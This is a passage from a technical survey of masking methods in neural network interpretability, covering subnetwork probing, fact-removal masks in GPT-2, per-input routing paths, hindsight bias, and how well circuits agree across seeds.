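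Specialisation also depends on how a network is built. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two groups of 100 neurons, each of which saw a different handwritten digit, and varied the number of connections between them. They trained masks to recognise one digit using only 5% of the weights, then counted how many of those weights lay in each group. The groups specialised strongly only when very few connections joined them. Two measures that don't use masks, one based on retraining an output layer and one on correlations between activations, showed the same pattern. Both began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between the groups were present, while the mask-based measure began to rise at a somewhat higher percentage. This is good evidence that the masks measured a real property of the networks.

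More recent work has revised the assumption that each individual weight belongs to one function. If functions instead occupy components spread across a whole weight matrix, as in the parameter decompositions of Bushnaq and colleagues, the weight masks for two separate functions can overlap heavily.

### Reading a language model with a mask

A probe tests whether a trained network encodes some property, such as each word's part of speech. Researchers usually train a small classifier on the network's activations as the probe. A weak classifier may miss encoded information, and a strong one may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead used a mask, in a method they call subnetwork probing. The mask can only remove parts of BERT, though a simple output classifier still has to turn the result into labels.

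They compared the mask with a classifier that had one extra hidden layer, and with fine-tuning, which trains all of BERT's weights. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding grammatical links between words, and finding the names of people, places and organisations.

| Task | Mask over neurons | Extra hidden layer | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
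| Grammatical links | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| Names | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |

The mask came closer to fine-tuning than the extra layer did on all three tasks. On a copy of BERT with every weight reset, where a good probe should score low, the mask scored lower than the extra layer on two of the three.

Cao and colleagues then limited how much information each probe could hold. An open-or-closed gate takes one bit, so a mask with one gate for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices takes 72 bits. This mask still did well on parts of speech and grammatical links, whereas the extra layer's accuracy had already dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits. These counts leave out the output classifier. Both probes need one, so the comparison between them is still fair, but getting labels out of BERT takes more than 72 bits in total.

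Cao and colleagues also used masks to locate each task in the network. They took the smallest subnetworks that still performed well and counted the open attention weights in each layer. The weights for parts of speech were concentrated in the lowest layers, those for grammatical links higher up, and those for names higher still. In a copy with a reset encoder, the open weights were spread evenly over the layers. Tenney and colleagues had found the same order of tasks in 2019 by training classifiers on each layer, a quite different method.

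The number of open weights in a layer is only a rough guide to the layer's importance, because a layer may need many weights for a minor contribution or only a few for an essential one. Closing the located weights in an otherwise intact model would be a stronger test.

### Splitting a compound task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, asked whether a network that learns a rule with two parts also learns the parts separately. In one task, the network sees four images, each showing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it. The network has to pick out the fourth, which breaks this rule. It could do this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by matching each image to a learned template for the whole rule.

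1. Train a network on the full rule, then freeze it.
2. Train a mask on one part alone, such as "inside", ignoring whether the shapes touch.
3. Test the masked network on sets where the odd image breaks only "inside", and on sets where it breaks only "touching".
4. Close the weights the mask kept, open all the others, and run both tests again.

If the network checks the parts separately, the mask should do better on "inside", and the inverted mask should do better on "touching". If it uses a template for the whole rule, neither should show a difference.

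They trained the masks with continuous sparsification, which uses no random draws. Each gate is g = σ(β × s), where s is trained and β grows to 200 during training. With s = 0.05, the gate is 0.51 when β is 1 and almost exactly 1 when β is 200. With s = −0.05, it ends almost exactly at 0. The gates move gradually from intermediate values toward 0 or 1, and the final mask keeps the weights with positive s.

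Lepori and colleagues ran this on two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, using three rules built from "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. They also ran it on a four-layer BERT, using sentences in which a subject had to agree with its verb or a pronoun with its antecedent. They trained three networks for each rule and three masks for each part. They left out a vision transformer because it didn't learn any of the rules well enough.

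This gives 16 combinations of network, rule and part. In all 16, the masked networks did significantly better on the part they were trained for. The inverted masks, which remove the weights found for that part, damaged the two parts to significantly different degrees in only 8. The inverted-mask result is more informative, because a mask trained on "inside" should fail on "touching" even if the network itself never separates them. Three of the ResNet50 and BERT results were also no different from those of randomly initialised networks.

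The masks ranged from about 0.2% to 42% of the gated weights, and their sizes don't always fit Lepori and colleagues' interpretation. For ResNet50 networks trained on "touching" and number, they suggest that a small, separate subnetwork handles "touching" while number is more spread out. But in two of the three networks, the masks they report for "touching" were on average 16 and 25 times larger than those for number.

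Their choice of settings also favoured a positive result. They tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and first gated layer for each network and part, and kept the one whose inverted mask separated the two parts best on validation data. The reported scores come from other data, so they aren't simply overfitted to the validation data, but they describe the most modular split the search found. The paper is better evidence that separate parts can exist than that networks typically have them.

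BERT models that started from pretrained weights split the rules more reliably than those trained from scratch. Pretraining made no clear difference for images.

### A subnetwork that beats its network

Masks can also test whether a network has learned a general rule or a collection of patterns. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that the network translates into moves. They then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked network did much worse on combinations such as "jump twice", even though the full network could handle them. In the LSTM, one of the networks they trained, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the "jump" move. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network had separate weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule for "twice".

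*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) both supports and complicates this conclusion. Kumon and Yanaka trained one small transformer from scratch to translate English into Japanese and another to turn sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. In the new sentences, such phrases modified an indirect object ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or the subject ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

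They then applied subnetwork probing, training the masks on some of the new sentences and testing them on others.

| Task | Phrase attached to | Full network | Masked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Logical formulas | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The masked networks did far better than the original networks. To find out how, Kumon and Yanaka used LEACE, a method that edits activations until no linear classifier can recover a chosen feature. Erasing all information about phrase boundaries cut the masked networks' accuracy to almost zero, so they did rely on grammar. But erasing only the boundaries of phrases attached to indirect objects reduced accuracy on those sentences much less. A network that used only the grammatical rule should have failed on them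 completely, so Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the masked networks also used a shortcut that didn't depend on the rule. In translation, the shortcut had formed by about epoch 200 of 500, while the masked network's accuracy kept improving.

This qualifies the idea behind both Lepori and colleagues' study and subnetwork probing, since a mask that performs a task well may not perform it in the way its name suggests. Kumon and Yanaka also don't resolve whether the rise from 0% to 57% in the translation task came from a hidden ability or one that the mask assembled. They trained the masks on correct answers to sentences of exactly the kind the full network got wrong, and the masks kept roughly half to 70% of the weights in most layers. Lepori and colleagues' masks were less likely to have assembled the ability, because their networks had already learned the compound rule almost perfectly.

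### Removing facts from GPT-2

All of these masks keep the weights that perform a function, whereas Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, trained masks to find weights whose removal makes GPT-2 lose particular facts. They took the facts from two databases, WordNet and ConceptNet, and turned each into a sentence with the last word missing, such as "A house is a" for "building". They used ten target sets, each with 11 to 40 related facts.

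The mask selects weights to remove, and training scores the network that remains. It has four goals:

- on the target facts, spread probability evenly over the whole vocabulary
- on other facts, match the original model's predictions
- on ordinary text from Wikipedia, match the original model's predictions
- remove as few weights as possible

Bayazit and colleagues gated only the upper half of the layers. They measured the effect in perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct words, so higher is worse. The table shows the increase in perplexity for GPT-2 small on the seven WordNet sets. Before any removal, perplexity was 162.4 on the target facts, 73.2 on other facts and 37.7 on ordinary text.

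| What was removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen by the mask (1.4%) | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights (1.4%) | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Neurons chosen by the mask (4.7% of weights) | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons (4.7% of weights) | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

As intended, the weight mask made predictions on the target facts far worse and hardly changed predictions on everything else. Neuron masks suppressed the target facts more strongly but also damaged other facts, perhaps because individual neurons take part in several functions. The weight masks were also selective on ConceptNet, where perplexity rose by 636.4 on target facts, 2.8 on other facts and 0.2 on ordinary text. On three WordNet sets, they raised the target perplexity by an average of 256 in GPT-2 medium, 5,780 in GPT-2 large and 536 in GPT-2 XL.

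Bayazit and colleagues also tested three of the sets on 20 paraphrases that they hadn't used in training, and the target perplexity still rose by 492 to 916. This makes it unlikely that the mask had only learned to disrupt one sentence template.

Each training goal was necessary. Without the goal of preserving other facts, perplexity on those facts rose by about 1,700, because the easiest way to suppress a few facts is to suppress all facts in the same format.

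Even before the masking, though, GPT-2 small gave the right word a probability of only about 0.6% (a perplexity of 162), and removing the weights lowered this to about 0.13%. The mask also removed around 600,000 weights, 1.4% of the roughly 42 million in the gated layers, for a set of only 11 to 19 facts. The model needs those weights for what little confidence it had in the facts, but this doesn't show that the weights store them, because closing the weights might instead block a route to the facts. Runs with different seeds also selected almost entirely different weights, with an IoU of only 3–4%.

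Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether the model could recover. They removed weights tied to the facts behind 363 questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and then fine-tuned the model on other questions. When they trained only an output layer, accuracy on the 363 questions was 14.4 percentage points lower than for a model with nothing removed. When they trained all the weights, it was only 3.6 points lower. Evidently, either the facts weren't permanently lost or the model could find other ways to answer.

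The two-sided test, which requires damage to the target and none elsewhere, has outlasted this method. The net score that Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed in 2026 has the same two parts. The parameter components of Bushnaq and colleagues could be removed instead of single weights.

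## Setting gates separately for each input

Researchers train most of the masks described so far on many examples of a task, and each gate has one value for all of them, as in the circuits that Gao and colleagues found in sparse models. Such a mask shows which units a network needs for that kind of problem. Researchers can also fit a new mask to each input to find which units the network needed for that particular answer.

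Suppose a network recognises dogs by their ears through unit 1 and by their tails through unit 2. Half the photos show only the ears and half only the tail. A task mask has to keep both units, so it doesn't show that each photo needs only one. Separate masks would keep unit 1 for the ear photos and unit 2 for the tail photos. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises standard circuit-finding methods for averaging scores over a dataset and returning one circuit, which assumes, without testing, that the network handles every example in the same way.

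The drawback of a per-input mask is that it may have thousands of gates but only one output, from one example, to match. By contrast, researchers can score a task mask on new examples.

### One mask per image

An image classifier such as VGG-16 consists mainly of filters, small pattern detectors that the network slides across the image. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern appears, called a channel. VGG-16 has about 4,200 of them. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, put one gate on each channel of a frozen VGG-16 and fitted the gates to one image at a time. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who traced the IOI circuit.)

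1. Run the original network on the image and save its probabilities for all 1,000 classes.
2. Start every gate at 1.
3. Adjust the gates for 30 steps to lower

   loss = −sum of p(original) × ln p(gated) + 0.05 × sum of the gates

4. After each step, move any gate outside the range from 0 to 10 back to the nearest limit.
5. Keep the gates with the lowest loss among those that leave the network's top answer unchanged. If no step meets this condition, set all the gates back to 1.

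The channels whose gates stay open form the image's "critical data routing path". The method doesn't use the true label, so it can also explain a wrong answer. A gate above 1 amplifies its channel, so the remaining channels can make up for the closed ones. The gated network may therefore use signals stronger than any in the original. The number of steps also matters because, with Wang and colleagues' learning rate and momentum, the penalty alone takes 29 steps to close a gate. A channel that makes no difference therefore closes just before training stops.

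They compared the method with two simpler ones, which repeatedly removed the 2% of weights or channels with the smallest values until the network's top answer changed. The table shows results on 50,000 ImageNet photos. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photos whose true class is among the network's five most probable.

| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 70.79% | 89.99% | 100% |
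| Removing small weights | 70.79% | 85.42% | 89.23% |
| Removing weak channels | 70.79% | 84.85% | 88.77% |
| Trained gates | 70.79% | 88.54% | 13.51% |

Top-1 accuracy is the same in every row because each method had to preserve the top answer. The trained gates kept far fewer channels, but the comparison favours them because the simpler methods stopped at the first removal that changed the answer and couldn't amplify the remaining channels. Wang and colleagues call the last column "sparsity", a term that has the opposite meaning in this report.

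They also closed each image's critical channels in the original network, starting with those with the largest gate values. Closing the top 1% of the path, which is five or six channels, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84%, and closing the whole path brought accuracy close to zero. Closing five or six random channels would be unlikely to lower accuracy so much, but closing a random 13.5% of the network might. The study didn't test random channels and compared only closing the largest gates first with closing the smallest first.

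### Paths for classes and for adversarial images

The gates for one image form a list of about 4,200 numbers, and Wang and colleagues used these lists to group images. Groups based on a single layer's gates matched the true classes better in higher layers. Within a class, grouping by the full lists separated images by layout. Photos of tench, a fish, fell into side views, anglers holding the fish, and a set of difficult images that included one turned on its side. For 100 classes, paid raters compared these within-class groups with groups based on the network's activations. They found the gate-based groups more consistent in 52% of comparisons, the activation-based groups more consistent in 22%, and no difference in the rest.

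Gates are linked to classes partly because they are trained to reproduce the network's class probabilities, so images with the same prediction should end up with similar gates near the output. The groups within a class are more interesting because the prediction doesn't explain them.

Researchers can find class-specific channels without training any gates. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) built one path per class in a VGG-16 trained on ten classes. In the last six convolutional layers, they kept the 10% of channels with the greatest activation and influence for that class. On average, the reduced networks accepted 98.6% of images from their own class and 11.0% of images from the others. If the ten classes were equally common, about half of the images a reduced network accepted would belong to the wrong class.

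An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered, too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues altered a photo of a tabby cat until VGG-16 classified it as a car wheel, then compared its gates with those of the original photo and of real car wheels. In higher layers, the altered photo's gates diverged from the original's and resembled those of car wheels. When the target was a tiger cat, the gates hardly diverged. The gates near the output had to reproduce the new answer, so the useful information is where the divergence begins. Wang and colleagues illustrated this with only three attacks.

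They then trained a classifier to detect adversarial images from the gates alone. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial image above a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector scored 0.905 after training on one image per class and 0.919 after training on five, compared with 0.847 for an earlier method. These scores cover only attacks aimed at a randomly assigned class. Wang and colleagues left out untargeted attacks because they tend to end in a class similar to the original, which makes the paths hard to tell apart. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to keep the gates looking normal.

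### Units that the original network didn't use

VGG-16 uses ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. On any given image, many neurons output zero. These inactive neurons contribute nothing to the answer, so an explanation of it shouldn't include them. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, checked whether per-image masks keep them anyway.

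A mask can do so because closing one neuron may switch on another. Suppose neuron B outputs 2 on an image, and neuron C and the network's output are

C = max(0, 3 − 2 × signal from B)

output = 1.5 × signal from B + signal from C

In the original network, C's total is 3 − 4 = −1, so C is inactive and the whole output of 3 comes from B.

| Gate on B | Gate on C | Signal from B | Signal from C | Output |
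|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only B and keeping only C give the same output with the same number of open gates, so the training objective has the same value for both. But C was inactive on this image, so a mask that keeps only C describes a computation the network didn't perform.

The starting values of the gates affect which mask training finds. If both gates start at 1, C is inactive, so a small change to its gate doesn't change the output, and the penalty closes it. If B's gate starts at 0.3 and C's at 0.8, B passes on only 0.6, which activates C, and the output is 2.34. Opening C's gate further then raises the output, while opening B's gate lowers it slightly because B suppresses C, so training will tend to close B's gate and keep C's open.

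Khakzar and colleagues first showed how severe the problem can be by using a search designed to produce it. The search repeatedly removed the active neuron with the smallest estimated effect on the output, but never removed an inactive one. On 1,000 ImageNet photos with 90% of VGG-16 closed, about 69% of the neurons it kept had been inactive in the original network. With the method of Wang and colleagues, the figure was about 8% when the gates started at 1, and random starting values between 0 and 1 gave worse results. Wang and colleagues had started their gates at 1 without discussing the importance of that choice. The formula that Khakzar and colleagues give has a gate for each neuron instead of each channel, so the 8% may not apply exactly to Wang and colleagues' original study.

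They also generated images that maximised the network's response through the selected neurons alone. When they started from a photo of figs, the neurons chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs, as did the trained gates initialised at 1. The other masks produced something close to noise. Overall, the results are a serious objection to fitting masks to single inputs, but a fairly mild one to the published routing paths.

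### Selecting neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting neurons by their contribution to the output in the intact network. Their simpler score is the derivative score from earlier, computed for one input and with the network's output in place of the loss. Their second score, a form of integrated gradients, averages the slope of the output over 50 steps as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. Both scores are zero for an inactive neuron, so the selection always leaves such neurons out, and their absence doesn't show that the chosen neurons are the right ones.

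To test the selection, they turned it into a map of important pixels. They fixed every unselected neuron at its own value on the image, so that no neuron could switch on or off because of the selection. They proved that the resulting network is linear in a small region around the image, so the slope of its output with respect to each pixel is constant there. They used these slopes as the map.

The maps changed, as they should, when Khakzar and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random ones. They also ran two other tests. In one, they removed the pixels that the map ranked lowest and measured the change in output. In the other, they removed the pixels it ranked highest and retrained the network. Lower scores are better in both.

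| Map based on | Lowest-ranked pixels removed, ImageNet | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged slopes of pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Averaged slopes of neurons | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |

Scoring neurons worked much better than scoring pixels directly, and about as well as Grad-CAM, an older method that doesn't select a pathway. The results support using the contribution scores to identify which pixels matter. They don't show that the selected neurons could produce the answer with the others closed. Khakzar and colleagues also didn't make pixel maps from the trained gates for comparison.

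### Fitting a mask after seeing the answer

Inactive neurons can let a mask produce the right output in the wrong way. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general problem, called hindsight bias. A search for the smallest mask on one input starts from the known answer and accepts any mask that happens to produce it.

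Their example is a network that reads a sequence of digits and reports whether there are more 8s than 1s. When the answer is yes, a single 8 is enough to reproduce it, so the search discards every other digit. But the network must count both 8s and 1s to be right on nearly all sequences. Similarly, when a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, a search may keep only the words of the answer and drop the question. The model then selects those words because no others are left.

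Their remedy, DiffMask, doesn't fit the gates to each input. It trains a small network to predict them from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. The gates act on the input tokens, and a closed gate passes on a trained replacement vector. At each layer the small network votes to keep a token (1) or drop it (0), and the gate at layer l is the product of the votes so far:

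gate = vote₀ × vote₁ × … × vote_l

One vote to drop a token is therefore enough. De Cao and colleagues trained the predictor on a whole dataset to close as many hard concrete gates as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. Because the predictor uses the same weights for every input, it can't fit its gates to the known answer for a single input. If the hidden states at some layer don't distinguish a necessary token from an unnecessary one, the predictor must treat them alike. A second version gates the hidden states instead of the input tokens.

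To check the method against a known mechanism, they trained a small network on the digit task, with any two digits as the query. Its first layer combined each digit with the query, and a recurrent layer then read the results in order. A plot of the first layer's hidden states showed that it separated the queried digits from the rest, so the recurrent layer had to do the counting. The correct explanation therefore gives equal weight to the hidden states of all the queried digits. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each method's weights and the correct ones. The divergence is zero for a perfect match and 0.32 if a method puts all the weight on one of three equally important digits.

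| Method | Divergence from the correct explanation |
|---|---|
| Exact search for the smallest subset | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Two methods that add noise | 0.18 and 0.24 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

DiffMask also gave sensible results layer by layer. The predictor kept every digit before the network had combined the digits with the query, and kept only the queried ones after the first layer.

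De Cao and colleagues then applied DiffMask to a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 37.9% without a mask and 38.3% with 46.3% of the input tokens masked. When they instead fitted the gates and replacement vectors to a single sentence, training masked every hidden state in every layer, because the replacement vectors had adapted to that sentence and could produce the answer without the original signal. Trained replacement values, such as those in optimal ablation, are therefore much riskier when fitted to one input than to a whole dataset.

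The predictor doesn't remove hindsight entirely. Hidden states near the output already contain the answer, so a gate predicted from them may reflect the decision rather than the evidence for it. A powerful predictor could also learn to identify unnecessary tokens even if the model never does. De Cao and colleagues used a simple predictor with one hidden layer, and report that other designs gave similar results. The method locates information in tokens and layers, but not in the heads or weights that process it.

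### Per-input masks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on single inputs mostly scores units instead of training gates. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) look for the connections behind a language model's answer to one prompt. They found that scoring connections on a single prompt was unreliable. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 connections from single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one circuit from the whole dataset recovered about 65%. They attribute this partly to noisy gradients, since averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. They also point to interactions between connections, which individual scores miss.

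Their solution is to score nine paraphrases of the prompt as well, build a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keep the circuit that best matches the model on the original prompt. On MMLU questions, circuits chosen this way with 1.3% of a Llama model's connections scored about 0.6 out of 1 for faithfulness. Circuits built by scoring only the original prompt needed 51.7% of the connections to reach that level.

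Choosing the best of ten circuits by testing them on the prompt they are meant to explain risks hindsight bias. To check for this, Wu and Barez compared the circuits from one IOI prompt and its paraphrases with the circuit from the whole dataset, each with 500 connections. All of them shared 66 connections, whereas two random circuits of that size would share about eight. The selected circuits evidently have something in common, but the same scoring method produced them all from similar sentences. In another test, on gender-biased prompts, removing gender-related features found through the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.063 in probability, from 0.542. Removing those found through the worst circuit reduced it by 0.011.

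Later work has also trained networks to predict masks. *EXP-CAM* (2025) trains an autoencoder to produce a small mask over the pixels of each image for a frozen classifier, then ranks the classifier's channels by their activation on the masked image. The parameter decompositions of Bushnaq and colleagues rely on predictions for each input, and their random and worst-case closures make training unlikely to keep a mask that works only by luck. Khadka knew of no earlier method for finding circuits of connections that learned a search procedure and applied it to behaviours outside its training.

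A per-input mask adds more to a task mask when the units are small. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored the units of five language models on 1,000 examples from each of six tasks, and took the top 10% for each example as its circuit. They then measured what share of each circuit consisted of units found in the circuits of at least half of the examples. The median was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% for neurons. A task mask over heads and blocks may therefore describe most single inputs well, while one over neurons would describe hardly any.

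The high figure partly reflects the scoring method. For the same task, a second method's circuits overlapped with the first's at an IoU of only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped at 0.56. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) argues that circuits are stable structures in the weights, not built anew for each input. The results for heads and blocks are compatible with this view, but the neuron results are harder to reconcile with it.

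A network may process two inputs in the same way even if their masks differ. Bayat Makou (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found 75 circuits for copying sequences in five language models, using tokens that ranged from rare to common. The circuits differed in structure but worked broadly on one another's inputs. Before claiming that a network handles two inputs differently, researchers should therefore run each input through the other's mask.

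## Checking whether a different mask would do as well

Even with the same network, task and prompts, changing the seed can change which gates stay open. Someone who trains only one mask therefore can't tell whether another run would have kept different units that perform the task just as well.

### How a tie breaks

At λ = 0.3, the best mask for the three-unit network keeps either unit 1 or unit 2. The total loss is 0.944 in both cases, and the output doesn't favour either unit, so a few random draws early in training can determine which gate closes.

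One seed then keeps only unit 1 and another keeps only unit 2, and both masks have a loss of 0.644. With the penalty λ at 0.1, every run keeps both units, so the overlap between seeds depends on the penalty as well as on the network.

Agreement between two runs is weak evidence that no other mask would do as well, because two seeds return the same unit half of the time in this network. Five seeds would all agree by chance in 1 case out of 16, and ten seeds in 1 out of 512.

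### A stable result and an unstable one

Csordás and colleagues checked the stability of their weight masks on ten small image classifiers. For each classifier, they picked ten random pairs of image classes and trained two masks per pair, giving 100 comparisons. The average IoU was 93.26%. Two random masks would overlap that much only if each kept about 96.5% of the weights. They used pairs of classes to get masks with as few open gates as possible, so the agreement is very probably not due to chance.

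Nam and colleagues got a very different result for attention heads. They fitted their gates with ten seeds for each model and task. 84.0% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one seed, but few heads kept the same role in all ten. The table gives the range over the four Llama models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten seeds | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten seeds | Interfering in at least one |
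|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 0.0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 0.0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% |

About 25.6% of heads facilitate syntax, so if every seed gave the same mask, both facilitating columns would show 25.6%. If each seed picked that many heads at random, about 95% of heads would facilitate in at least one seed and almost none in every seed. The syntax results are closer to the random case. The mathematics results, where 52.6% of heads facilitate, are about halfway between the two cases.

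In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads facilitated syntax in at least one seed and 57.2% interfered with it in at least one. These shares add up to 129.3%, so at least 29.3% of the heads facilitated syntax in one seed and interfered with it in another. One run is therefore not enough evidence to call a head harmful to syntax.

### Why the two results differ

Part of the gap comes from how agreement was measured. Csordás and colleagues compared two masks at a time, while the "all ten seeds" columns require ten masks to agree. A unit with a 95% chance of staying open in each run will be open in all ten only about 60% of the time. This can't explain why some heads switch from helping to harming, though.

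The networks also differ in size and probably in redundancy. Csordás and colleagues trained their classifiers without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training and so encourages redundancy. They point out that if a network has several redundant sets of weights, runs with different seeds will find different ones, so even a perfect method will give an overlap below 100%. The Llama models have 1 to 8 billion parameters, which leaves plenty of room for redundancy.

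Bayat Makou ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, a family of open language models, with new random prompts each time. The overlap between runs was 0.795 in the model with 70 million parameters and 0.385 in the one with 1.4 billion. Chance explains some of this decline, because the small model's circuits kept 30.9% of its connections and the large model's only 2.8%. The number of connections to choose from doesn't fully explain it either, because the models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters have similar numbers of connections (11,467 and 10,009) but overlaps of 0.589 and 0.478.

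Model size doesn't fully explain the head-gating results. The share of heads that always facilitated syntax was about 1% in all four Llama models, and the smallest model had the highest share for mathematics. Mathematics may give steadier results across runs because it needs more of the heads, which leaves fewer spare ones to swap in. Its longer answers also weaken the push on the gates relative to the task, and a weak push leaves redundant heads open in every run, as λ = 0.1 did in the three-unit network.

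The weight masks agreed best of all, so finer units aren't necessarily less stable. In language models, however, Li and Subramani found that circuits of neurons varied far more between examples than circuits of heads and blocks. But with the coarser circuits, closing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy about as much as closing another task's. Masks can therefore agree because they all contain units that the model needs for almost any task.

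The training objective has a large effect too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on IOI by running Edge Pruning with several seeds. When training matched the model's full output, the lowest overlap between runs was 0.340. When training rewarded only the right answer, the lowest overlap fell to 0.064, and the average circuit shrank from 499 connections to 320. Matching the full output rules out many masks that would get the name right, so the ones that remain are more alike.

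| Study | Gated units | Network | Overlap between runs (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Weights | Small image classifier | 93% |
| Bayat Makou | Connections | Pythia, 70 million parameters | 80% |
| Bayat Makou | Connections | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 39% |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Connections | GPT-2 small | Usually 50–70% |
| Chen and colleagues, matching the model | Connections | GPT-2 small | At least 34% |
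| Chen and colleagues, matching the answer | Connections | GPT-2 small | At least 6% |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Weights to remove | GPT-2 small | 3–4% |

### Backup heads

Redundant components may not be noticeable until a gate closes. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a few attention heads copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that do this copying when the main heads' gates close. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

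Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference. When its gate closes, later heads compensate for 70% of the loss, about the share in the measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so the logit difference drops by only 0.6. Closing a second head that adds 1.0 and has no backup lowers the logit difference by the full 1.0. A test that closes one head at a time would rank the second head above the first, even though the first contributes twice as much in the intact network.

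A small drop therefore shows that the network can perform almost as well without the head, but the head may still contribute to the output. To measure the head's direct contribution, a researcher can close only the connection from the head to the output. Later heads then receive their usual input and don't compensate, so the drop in this example would be 2.0. Closing the whole head gives a drop of 0.6, so the compensation is 1.4.

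A trained mask can also score well by keeping only backup heads, which contribute little in the intact network but switch on when the main head is closed. Comparing each kept head's output under the mask with its output in the original network would reveal this.

In another kind of redundancy, several routes write the answer at the same time. Bayat Makou cites a study that found this in a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, where each route drew on a different part of the text. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-2 small reached 86.7% accuracy on IOI with only three connections open. These run from the input to the first neuron layer, from there to the value input of a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The researchers then closed these three connections and left the rest of the model intact.

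| Connections closed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model needs at least two of these three connections, and with fewer than two it gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one more often than not. Testing the connections one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters. The three form a chain, and breaking one link of a simple chain should do as much damage as breaking them all, so presumably they also feed other routes.

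### How many explanations fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every circuit that perfectly reproduced a network's output, and every valid way of interpreting the circuit's neurons as logical operations. One XOR network had 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 interpretations in total.

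One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron that is active when either input is true computes "or" if high activation means "true", but "neither" if low activation means "true". The interpretation of the next neuron can change to match, and the network's output stays the same.

Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks and fewer in networks trained on more tasks. They also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so.

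Tiny networks might be a special case, so later studies looked for the same problem in language models. To find alternatives, Chen and colleagues trained one mask over the connections of GPT-2 small, then another with an extra penalty on every connection the first had kept. In the three-unit network, an extra penalty of 0.1 on unit 1 would raise the total for keeping it from 0.944 to 1.044, and training would then favour unit 2.

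On IOI, this produced two masks with 1,158 and 1,289 open connections that both got every answer right. They shared only 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1%. Two random masks of these sizes would share about 46. On the other common tasks they tried, the overlap was 5% to 11%. In another experiment, they trained 20 masks from different seeds without the extra penalty. The masks averaged 987 connections. Of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one mask, only 20 appeared in all of them.

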